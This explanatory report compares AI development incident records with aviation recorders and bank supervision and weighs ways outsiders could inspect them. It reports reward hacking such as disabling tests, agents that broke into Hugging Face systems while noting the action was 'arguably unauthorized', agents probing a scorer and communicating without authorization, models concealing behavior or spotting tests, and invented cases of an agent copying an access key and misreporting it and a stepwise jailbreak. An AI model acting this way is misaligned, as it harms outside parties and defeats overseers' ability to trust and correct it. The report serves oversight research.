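# Incident records peculiar to AI development, and whether an outside inspector could use them

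## Four kinds of AI development record, and what banks and airlines keep

Incident records in AI development are the notes, logs and stored files that first show trouble with an AI model while a company is still training it, testing it or trying it out with its own staff. Engineers write them, or set up software to write them, mainly for each other. Airlines and banks also keep records of trouble, and over several decades laws have established who may see those records and how long they must be kept. AI developers hold some evidence that has no close match in either industry, and it is an open question whether an outside inspector could use it.

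Meta published an early example, a 114-page logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 specialized chips between November 2021 and January 2022. The run diverged more than once, meaning that the model's prediction error rose when it should have fallen. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the engineers fixed this by lowering the learning rate (the setting that governs how far each step of training moves the model) and restarting from an earlier saved copy. They chose the copy by watching two internal readings that tended to go wrong along with the error. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Separately, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Meta AI hoped that newcomers to the field would learn from the logbook.

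Most notes of this kind are dull, since a diverged run wastes money but usually harms nobody. An inspector might still want them, because the finished model depends on the steps the engineers took to produce it. If the model later behaves strangely, an inspector could learn from the notes which settings changed halfway, on what day, and which saved copies were made just before and after the change. The inspector could then ask someone to test both copies. The dates would also give some idea of how quickly the staff noticed a problem.

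### From training to use inside the company

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those numbers on data or tasks, often for weeks and on thousands of chips. Software tracks the prediction error, called the loss, throughout the run. A sudden rise in the loss is called a loss spike. Some spikes pass by themselves, but others turn into the kind of divergence that Meta's engineers had to repair. The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters that the engineers can go back to.

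Many models then go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward whatever earned a high score. The task, the tools the model may use and the automatic scorer together make up an environment. Scorers have flaws, so a model can earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the task is to repair a program and the scorer counts passing tests, a model can get full marks by disabling the tests, and RL will reinforce that behavior as readily as it would an honest repair.

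Reward hacking can leave evidence because many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before and between their actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent under evaluation whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests. A transcript is the stored record of one model run, with its instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

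Before release, developers measure what a model can do and red-team it, which means they deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. The developer's own staff and systems may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it includes models that the company never releases. Problems at this stage can affect outsiders. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems of the company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of that activity HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model".

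Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Safety engineers in older industries use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. Much of what is in a developer's files would count as a hazard or near miss, and a good deal of it would count as neither.

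### The four record types

A training-run fault note is an engineer's record of a loss spike, crash, bad batch of data or bug in the training code, and of what the engineer did about it.

> *Invented example.* 14 March, 02:40. Loss jumped from 1.9 to 3.4 at step 81,200 and kept climbing. Stopped the run and restarted from the step 80,000 checkpoint with the learning rate down by a third, skipping the data in between. Stable since 04:15. Cause unknown. Possibly the new code dataset?

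Signs of reward hacking are evidence in a score, transcript or automatic alert that a model cheated on a task during training. Software may produce and store this evidence without anyone looking at it.

In an invented example, a model scores 1.0 on attempt 48,113 of run 7 in the environment "repair-parser". An alert records that the model overwrote the test file and that the parser is still broken. There were 212 similar alerts in the past six hours, and no one has reviewed this one or acted on it.

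An internal behavior report is an employee's written account of something strange a model did while they were using it at work. It might be a formal ticket or two lines in a chat channel.

> *This example is invented.* "I asked the agent to tidy up my code. It also copied my access key into another team's project, and when I asked about that, it said the key was already there. Is this a bug? Does anyone collect these? I've linked the transcript."

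A red-team finding describes an attack on a model or safeguard, how often the attack worked, and usually what the developer changed afterwards.

> In an invented example, Finding 31 describes an attack on pre-release checkpoint C that split a forbidden request into eleven harmless-looking steps. The checkpoint answered in full in 6 of 20 tries, and the finding was rated high severity. After a filter update, it answered in full in 1 of 20. Forty transcripts were stored, and a person read 4 of them in full.

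These records begin in different ways. An engineer writes the fault note when a run stops, so that the next shift knows why. Red-teamers write up findings as part of their job. Software generates alerts about reward hacking, but someone has to build it and decide what it should look for. An internal behavior report exists only if an employee notices something odd and decides to write it up.

An entry alone would seldom explain an event. To find out why an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) caused harm, Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators obtain activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. A linked transcript covers much of what the activity logs would show, but little of the rest. Public databases of AI incidents offer even less, because contributions are voluntary and developers usually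 leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

### Flight recorders

Aviation has the clearest example of a record made for outsiders. An airliner carries two recorders, one of which, the flight data recorder, stores measurements. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the rule for US airlines in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), lists 91 measurements, including altitude, heading and brake pressure. An airliner built after August 19, 2002 must record the first 88. The last three concern the rudder system of the Boeing 737. An appendix sets the range, accuracy and recording interval for each measurement, and the recorder must run continuously from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll.

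Raw values on a recorder mean little by themselves. The rule therefore requires a correlation, with enough points of comparison, between the recorded values and the quantities they represent, and the airline must keep the documents needed to convert one into the other. An investigator can then convert the recording into feet, knots and degrees without help from the airline's engineers.

An airline must keep flight recorder data from the last 25 hours of operation, but outside an accident it need not keep any of the data for more than 60 days. If an accident or other serious occurrence ends the flight and requires immediate notice to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, the airline must remove the recorder from the aircraft and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

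Until recently, cockpit voice recorders, which capture speech and other sounds on the flight deck, kept only the last two hours. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, for reasons that have some bearing on AI. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft waiting there before it climbed away. Nobody was hurt. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the event had been, the recorder had overwritten the audio, and the NTSB had no direct evidence of what the pilots had perceived or decided. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten its data, and at least 14 later investigations had the same problem.

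A near miss is especially exposed to this kind of loss because the aircraft flies on and the recorder keeps recording over old audio, whereas a crash cuts the power and so preserves the recording. Longer loops cost little, at most about $5,209 per new aircraft, the FAA estimates. Existing airliners have until May 16, 2030 to comply, according to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, so some may still have two-hour recorders.

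Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds. They feared leaks and discipline, and the Teamsters and several individual commenters also warned that crews would talk less freely. The FAA responded partly by citing existing limits. Under eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*, the agency does not use the voice recording in any civil penalty or certificate action. The operator owns the recorder. After an accident, an NTSB laboratory reads out its data, and the recorder is returned to the operator when the investigation ends. The FAA has no jurisdiction over what the owner does with the recording after that.

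### Confidential near-miss reports

Recorders miss what people noticed but no sensor measured. In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect those observations. The system grew out of a failure to pass on a warning. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a United Airlines crew had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. The airline had discussed the incident only within the company.

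Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily sent NASA 106,087 reports in 2023. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics themselves, screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. They sort every report into broad categories and select some for full analysis, in which they translate the narrative into a fixed coding scheme. NASA then returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It destroys the original report once processing is finished and puts the coded, anonymous version in a public database, where it stays available for anyone to search.

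People file reports partly because filing protects them. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to fine people or suspend their licenses for a violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if they reported it to NASA within ten days and had no earlier violation on file from the past five years. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for the reports. These protections don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

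NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. An inspector can learn from them what kinds of trouble people are seeing, but cannot rely on them alone to confirm that a particular event happened as told.

### Bank records

Unlike both aviation cases, bank supervision doesn't require something to go wrong first. Title 12 of the US Code lets an examiner of a national bank thoroughly examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner may read the bank's books and records even though the bank owns them. How long a bank must keep a record depends on its type. For certain records under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, the general requirement is five years, according to BankersOnline's *Retention of 314(a) records*.

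Banks also collect data on operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud and fire. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wants ten years of this data from banks that use it to calculate how much capital they need. Banks sort the losses into seven standard event types and record the amount, dates and cause of each. The committee's threshold is €20,000, so the required data leave out near misses, meaning failures that happened to cost nothing. Any scheme that copied the threshold would have the same gap. The standard binds a bank only once its national regulator has adopted it.

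The bank record most like an employee's note about a misbehaving model is the suspicious activity report. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, every bank must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. Bank staff judge what is suspicious, often about conduct that turns out to be innocent, and the bank must record that judgment on a dated, standard form. National banks must keep the report and its supporting papers for five years from filing, according to the rule text reproduced by CaseMine, a legal database. The supporting papers count as part of the filing, so under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) the bank has to hand them over on request to its supervisors, to law enforcement and to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that handles financial crime. A supervisor can therefore see the evidence behind the summary without arguing each time about whether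 it belongs to the report.

### Five properties

The aviation and bank records share five properties, some of them loosely. First, they have a fixed format, even if analysts impose it afterwards on a free narrative, as with ASRS. Second, readers understand what produced the record and how it tends to err. For a flight data recorder, that understanding comes from calibration. An ASRS narrative has a human author who may be mistaken or self-serving, and readers have a lifetime's practice with such accounts. Third, the law determines who owns the record and who else may demand it. Fourth, a rule sets how long it is kept, whether 25 hours or ten years. Fifth, people outside the company that made the record are trained to read it: NTSB laboratory staff, NASA's analysts and bank examiners.

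The instrument may be the hardest of these to supply for AI records. A flight data recorder works independently of the pilot, whereas a chain of thought comes from the model under investigation, and training can change it. Ezell and colleagues point to experiments in which penalizing models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide the behavior. Investigators can partly substitute for calibration by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes with the evidence edited, to see what it does.

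Trained readers are also scarce, and the developer's own staff may not be able to explain what they find. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. One possible outside reader is an embedded assessor, an evaluator with continuing, staff-like access inside a developer. Investigators can also use an analysis agent, an AI model that reads and summarizes transcripts when there are too many for people to read. Neither has decades of practice to draw on, as bank examiners and NTSB laboratories do.

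The table sets the four AI record types against the five properties.

| AI record | Fixed format | Known instrument | Legal owner | Retention rule | Trained readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run fault notes | Do developers use any common form? | Partly: software measures the loss, engineers infer the cause | The developer, but may an inspector demand them? | How long do notes and checkpoints last? | The run's own engineers; anyone else? |
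| Signs of reward hacking | Scores have one; do the alerts? | How much cheating does the monitoring software miss? | Who decides which transcripts an outsider sees? | Do transcripts outlast the training run? | Can analysis agents do the reading? |
| Internal behavior reports | Is there a form at all? | An employee who happened to notice | Does ownership change if a partner's data is in the report? | Does any AI law set a period? | Does anyone outside the team read them? |
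| Red-team findings | Do different testers' reports match? | Can a second tester repeat the attack? | The developer or the outside tester? | Do the transcripts survive, or only the summary? | Does anyone read the transcripts in full? |

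## Three views on how outsiders should inspect these records

Since the Hugging Face incident, AI developers, evaluators and critics have proposed different ways for outsiders to inspect such records. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, and some critics want inspectors with the powers of a crash investigator. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI with evidence that no bank or airline holds, such as a model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI ran its own investigation, brought in advisers to check it, and published the results.

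### Inspection on the bank and aviation model

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host a team of embedded assessors (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The assessors would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

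Anthropic began doing this in October with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff will therefore see private material and publish their conclusions. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

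Bank examiners do not wait for a failure, and in this respect the comparison suits AI records well. Most fault notes and reward-hacking alerts never lead to anything outsiders would hear about, so an inspector who came only after accidents would miss them. An evaluator already in the building can read a note while the run is still going and ask the engineer who wrote it what it means. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to employees.

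METR has less authority than a bank examiner, who has a legal right to inspect, because it is at Anthropic by invitation. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff, and that its people are too close socially to Anthropic's employees to pass the independence test for an accountant. Anthropic announced its terms a month after Gyges wrote this, and they include a promise not to veto what METR publishes. That promise does not oblige Anthropic to let METR in next year. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

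After METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face incident, one reader called for a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates aviation accidents in the US. If developers did not agree to this voluntarily, the reader wanted lawmakers to consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

The NTSB's powers give an idea of what this would involve. Its chairwoman explained in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026) that Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States. An airline therefore cannot decline an investigation. At its hearings, the NTSB takes sworn testimony for the public record, and it can subpoena unwilling witnesses. Its own staff then write the final report and present it to the board at a public meeting, as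 the NTSB (2026) explained at the same hearing.

The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records of its policies and of how it had handled rogue AI activity. But a congressional inquiry like this starts after a public scandal and depends on a particular senator's interest, while bank examination continues even when nobody is paying attention.

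Anthropic has endorsed the comparison with banks, and its critics say the comparison would hold if the law required inspection.

### Crash investigators need the manufacturer's engineers too

One objection to compulsory inspection is that an outsider would not understand the records. A fault note may refer to a dataset by its nickname, or to software that exists only inside the company. The engineers would have to explain the note, and they work for the company under inspection.

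Crash investigators have the same problem, and the NTSB handles it through its party system. NTSB staff lead the investigation and invite organizations with useful technical knowledge to join as parties. These usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. The parties send engineers and other specialists, not lawyers, to work in groups under an NTSB investigator. At the end the parties may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause.

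The NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers, so relying on a company's engineers should not by itself disqualify an inspector. It matters more whether the inspector can check what the engineers say. After a loss spike, an inspector could question two engineers separately and compare their answers with the note, the run's stored measurements and the checkpoints. A law like the one for national banks would also let the inspector question the company's officers under oath.

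The party system has failed badly at least once. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, crashed in 1996, the NTSB made Boeing a party to the investigation. Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies proving or disproving the theory that vapor in the center fuel tank had ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of flammable vapor in the tanks of military 747s. The NTSB commissioned the Rand Corporation, a research institute, to review its methods. In 2000, Rand concluded that the party system was key to the NTSB's investigations, but warned that the parties' conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of some investigations.

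The Boeing episode matters for AI because a subpoena does little to help an investigator obtain a document they have never heard of. An inspector who does not know whether a developer logs reward hacking cannot tell whether the developer withheld a log or never kept one.

The party system lets an inspector draw on engineers' knowledge, but it can't help when the engineers don't know the answer either. An inspector with full legal powers could have made OpenAI testify under oath about why its model became so flattering in 2025, but would still have obtained only a hypothesis.

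### New kinds of evidence

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by METR and Redwood at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident. It reports on one investigation and doesn't propose a general scheme, so the investigators' view of what an inspector needs has to be inferred mostly from the questions they asked and the material they used or lacked.

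They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Four would be familiar to a crash investigator: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what happened in what order, and whether the test itself contributed. The other three were about how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together, and whether they took steps to conceal their actions, which a crash investigator never has to ask about a mechanical part such as a rudder.

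To answer questions like these, the investigators used about 1,300 transcripts with raw, unsummarized chains of thought. The raw text helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had worked out the answers to their test tasks early on. From the agents' actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal something. Their reasoning showed instead that they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer by a forbidden method, so they went looking for information about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

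The reasoning also bears on what the developer should repair. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an extract in which an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". A log of commands would look the same whether a model misunderstood a limit or recognized it and carried on. Clearer instructions may be enough in the first case, but the second requires different training or tighter controls.

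An inspector may need the model as well as its transcripts. Wijk and colleagues list three topics that METR's earlier proposal for such investigations included but this investigation did not cover: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. Transcripts from a single week cannot settle what a model would have done in other circumstances. Someone would have to run the model in a changed situation. The investigators could not do this with HPIM because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off access to it, even for OpenAI's own researchers.

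Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI incident can resample the model involved as often as their budget allows, provided a copy still exists and someone permits it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This is valuable evidence about the cause, and reading the records could not have produced it. METR and Redwood did not check this result because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

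Interviews gave the investigators information that was in neither the transcripts nor the model. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had chosen the transcripts it gave them. They found that the first batch came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that had behaved differently. One researcher also mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This may help explain why the agents followed one another's requests, though investigating it was out of scope.

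Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a more general case for this sort of access. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late because some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. These reasons for access apply even if no incident has occurred. In early 2026, four developers took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

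Bank-style law could still be useful. A statute could give inspectors a right to examine the model and its raw reasoning and to conduct interviews, just as existing law gives bank examiners a right to examine the books. The conflict is with a narrower proposal that would copy examiners' powers over documents and officers but leave out access to the model.

### Investigation by the developer

On July 21, the day it disclosed its part in the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review what had happened, with external advisers and under the oversight of a board committee, and then publish a technical report. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure on the company to share information sooner. OpenAI gave no firm date at that point, and the report came out on August 26.

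The best argument for this approach is that the developer can look anywhere. Almost all the transcripts METR and Redwood reviewed dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI's published timeline goes back to April 20, the date of the first known case of agents leaving a file on an internal server that they were supposed to use only for installing software. It continues through training runs in May and an outage in early July. OpenAI's staff could follow the behavior from training into testing because they had records of both.

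They also ran their latest monitoring software on old training data and found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents had become more frequent during a run that contributed to HPIM. This partly explains how the behavior arose, one of the topics that METR and Redwood had to leave out. OpenAI also knew that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An outsider would have needed the company's past results to notice this overlap.

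A developer can also act quickly. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21. Its staff could stop runs and cut off access to the model as they learned more. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29.

Not everything can be published, since technical details can help attackers and training details can help competitors. Anthropic gives these two reasons for withholding some material, and OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could publish about its intellectual property. On this view, advisers bound by confidentiality check the full evidence, and the public gets the parts that are safe to release. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board each reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

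The company decides what the public learns about its own mistakes. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. The accompanying blog post quotes the models more than a dozen times, but in short extracts that OpenAI picked.

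OpenAI did disclose some things that reflect badly on it. For instance, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and OpenAI accepts that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Readers can credit the company for saying so, but they can't find out what else the files contain. Aviation had the same problem before NASA set up its reporting system, when United Airlines' 1974 warning stayed inside the company.

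### Where the holders agree

In practice these groups have worked together. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, asked them to add the question about whether the test had contributed, and invited them back twice to look at more data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the work, calls the access "an excellent precedent", although the investigators admit that a worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of their judgment calls. METR supplies the evaluators whom Anthropic compares to bank examiners. Anthropic insists that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, a position consistent with OpenAI's.

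None of the companies discussed here argues that a developer should investigate alone, and even the NTSB works with manufacturers. The three views differ over who decides what the outsider sees and how much the outsider needs to see to reach a useful conclusion. Four factual questions bear on these disagreements.

### The points in dispute

The most basic question is whether developers make and read these records. If they write down faults, log reward hacking and have people look at the results, then OpenAI's approach is plausible, because the company will usually know about its own problems. If the records exist but nobody reads them, the case for a resident inspector is stronger. If nobody makes them, giving inspectors access won't help. A law would first have to require the records, as the FAA does with its list of flight measurements. That would favor the aviation model, though more for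 its rules on recording than for its investigators.

How long the records last affects when an inspector has to arrive. If transcripts and checkpoints survive for years, a developer can investigate first and outsiders can check the work later, so OpenAI's approach carries less risk. If they disappear within weeks, the inspector must already be inside the company, or a law must set a minimum retention period. If the transcripts survive but the checkpoints do not, nobody could rerun the model, which would hurt METR and Redwood's approach most.

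The case for compelling access depends on how developers' control over voluntary access affects investigations. If developers have given invited investigators everything they needed, and the redactions and limits on scope did not change the conclusions, voluntary access would look adequate and a new law would be hard to justify on this ground. If the limits kept investigators away from important questions, or if a company could end access when the findings became awkward, that would favor the critics who want powers like the NTSB's.

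The best form of inspection also depends on who can interpret the records. If a trained outsider can understand them from the files alone, ordinary examination on the bank model would be enough. If the outsider needs the engineers' help, the party system is a workable precedent. If the files make sense only alongside raw reasoning and a running copy of the model, that would support METR and Redwood's approach, whether or not the law required it. OpenAI's approach would gain the most support if outsiders repeatedly got things wrong that its own staff got right. Even the engineers may be unable to explain the records, in which case developers would need to keep better ones before it mattered much who inspected them.

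## Are faults in training runs written down?

Teams that train models in the open write down a great deal about what went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a logbook for any of their current models, so outsiders usually learn of a fault in training only if the company announces it.

Most faults are hardware breakdowns. While training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. About half came from faulty chips or their memory. Other faults come from the training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to text with hardly any variety, such as a single token (a word or piece of a word) repeated throughout a passage. Badly chosen settings and bugs in the training code can also make a run diverge.

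Software can record much of this automatically. At each step it can store the loss, the learning rate, the speed of training and the size of the gradient, which is the adjustment that training computes for the parameters. Configuration files hold the settings, and the program that assigns jobs to machines records when they start and stop. But *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, points out that curves do not show why someone changed a setting or stopped a run early. An engineer has to write down those reasons.

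### One line from Meta's logbook

Meta's engineers kept notes as well as curves while they trained OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that publishing the notes would show how much human work a run takes when the hardware or the training process becomes unstable. OPT-175B took a lot of this work. A bug in the code that split the model across chips spoiled some early tuning runs, and the team abandoned a full-scale attempt, run 11, for a new line of attempts numbered 12.

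*Infrastructure and platforms for training* quotes a typical entry: "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". A node is one computer in the cluster and holds several of the 992 chips. All the chips work on the same step, so one dead node can halt the whole run. Requeuing a job returns it to the queue in Slurm, the program that assigned jobs to machines, so that it can resume from the last checkpoint on a healthy set of nodes. The 12 refers to the series of attempts that replaced run 11, and 52a looks like the label of one restart within that series.

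A reader who has worked all that out knows that a computer failed and that someone meant to carry on. The line does not identify the node, or show how many steps the team lost or whether anyone changed a setting at the same time. To find out, an outsider would need Slurm's list of nodes, the loss curve, and the settings of 12.52a and of the attempt before it, and would have to know that these files existed. Another entry, "We need to swap out 68", presumably refers to node 68.

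Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run restarted automatically more than 70 times, in addition to at least 35 manual restarts. They inferred this because the team had replaced over 100 machines but had restarted the run by hand far less often, so software had probably handled the rest. Although the project kept detailed notes, apparently nobody had a direct count of the automatic restarts.

The notes are more useful on the repairs. Early in training, the engineers lowered the limit for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping shrinks any gradient above the limit, so that one bad batch of data cannot move the parameters too far. The engineers restarted from checkpoints where the loss-scaling factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the final layer's outputs would shrink. The software multiplied the loss by this factor so that very small numbers would not round to zero.

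### Other open projects

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list kept by the engineers Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, has six public logbooks from 2021 to 2023. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Two of the six belong to BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers that trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. BigScience let people follow the run live on Twitter and on a public page of training curves. The earlier log may be more informative. It covers experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model, which kept failing within the first few thousand steps. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* explains that the team eventually traced the failures to a default setting in its software. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and the default gave them a spread of 0.02, which was far too wide for a model of that size. For BLOOM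 the team used the square root of 1/(3 × 14,336), or about 0.0048, where 14,336 is the model's internal width. BLOOM then trained without stability problems. An inspector who asked only for the log of the final run would have missed the failures that explain the setting.

Rollbacks hide failures in a similar way. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, the stretch they abandon drops out of the final model's history, along with any spikes in it. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models analyzed the abandoned branches as well as the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model. The team scored each loss value by how abnormal it was compared with recent values, and counted scores above 5 as spikes. The vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same detector to a newer family of models, the largest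 of which has 375 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 52 percent of spikes came that early, so an inspector could not safely stop reading after the first few weeks.

Even step numbers and logged readings can mislead. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that the checkpoint at step 3,009 of a 120-billion-parameter model was unreadable. The engineers started the next stage of training from step 2,909 instead, so the logs contain two different sets of values for the same hundred steps. When the Mellum2 team moved its run to another cluster, one reading shifted because the software added up the figure differently, although the model was behaving as before.

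Experts can disagree about what they see in a log. Marin, an open lab, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in public and got many more loss spikes than with a smaller one. Marin recalls that some people said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the spikes became persistent around step 70,000. Marin settled on QK norm as the fix, a change to the model's design that keeps certain internal values from growing too large.

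Reinforcement learning logs need the same care. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes six successive attempts to stabilize training on software tasks, with a rule that each attempt should change only one thing. Such a rule makes it possible to tell which change helped, but the summary of the sixth attempt lists five settings, including a lower learning rate and a limit of ten turns per task. An inspector would need the configuration files to see which were new.

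The most checkable record is *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Normally nobody can repeat a training run exactly, because computers round off after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues forced every machine to use the same order. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. They report that engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and that two abnormal batches made the software skip ten of the run's 80,957 steps.

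This was a small model, with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 48 chips. Exact replay also reproduces any mistake in the code, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. Donaghy and colleagues found one such mistake before they completed the released run. Part of their code sent back gradients of zero, and another part of the model grew steadily to compensate. They noticed only because the overall gradient began to rise slowly about a quarter of the way through the planned training data.

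### What closed developers have disclosed

Google has given a brief account of spikes in the training of an older model, PaLM. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* reports that the PaLM team saw dozens of them at irregular intervals and never found the root cause. The team got past them by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data that might have been responsible. This suggests that somebody at Google kept a record, but an outsider cannot use the summary to check which data the team skipped.

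The companies very probably keep on-call notes. Idle machines cost Meta $2,500 an hour, according to its logbook, and a developer with a much larger cluster has more reason to tell the next shift what happened. This is only a guess based on incentives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything that shows who writes such notes, whether they include every change of settings, or whether anyone outside the training team reads them.

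There is better evidence that OpenAI keeps machine records. After the Hugging Face incident, its staff ran new monitoring software on old training data. They have also searched past runs for a mistake in how the company scored its models.

### Faults that could change a model's behavior

An inspector concerned with safety could skip most entries in a log like Meta's. If a machine fails and the run resumes from a checkpoint with the right data in the right order, the inspector has little reason to expect the finished model to behave differently.

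It is less certain whether loss spikes harm a model. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biology, used data the model had not trained on to compare checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. It found no meaningful increase in prediction error, and the loss recovered each time without intervention. That is reassuring about average performance, but the loss is averaged over a huge amount of text, so a change in how a model acts in rare situations would barely move it.

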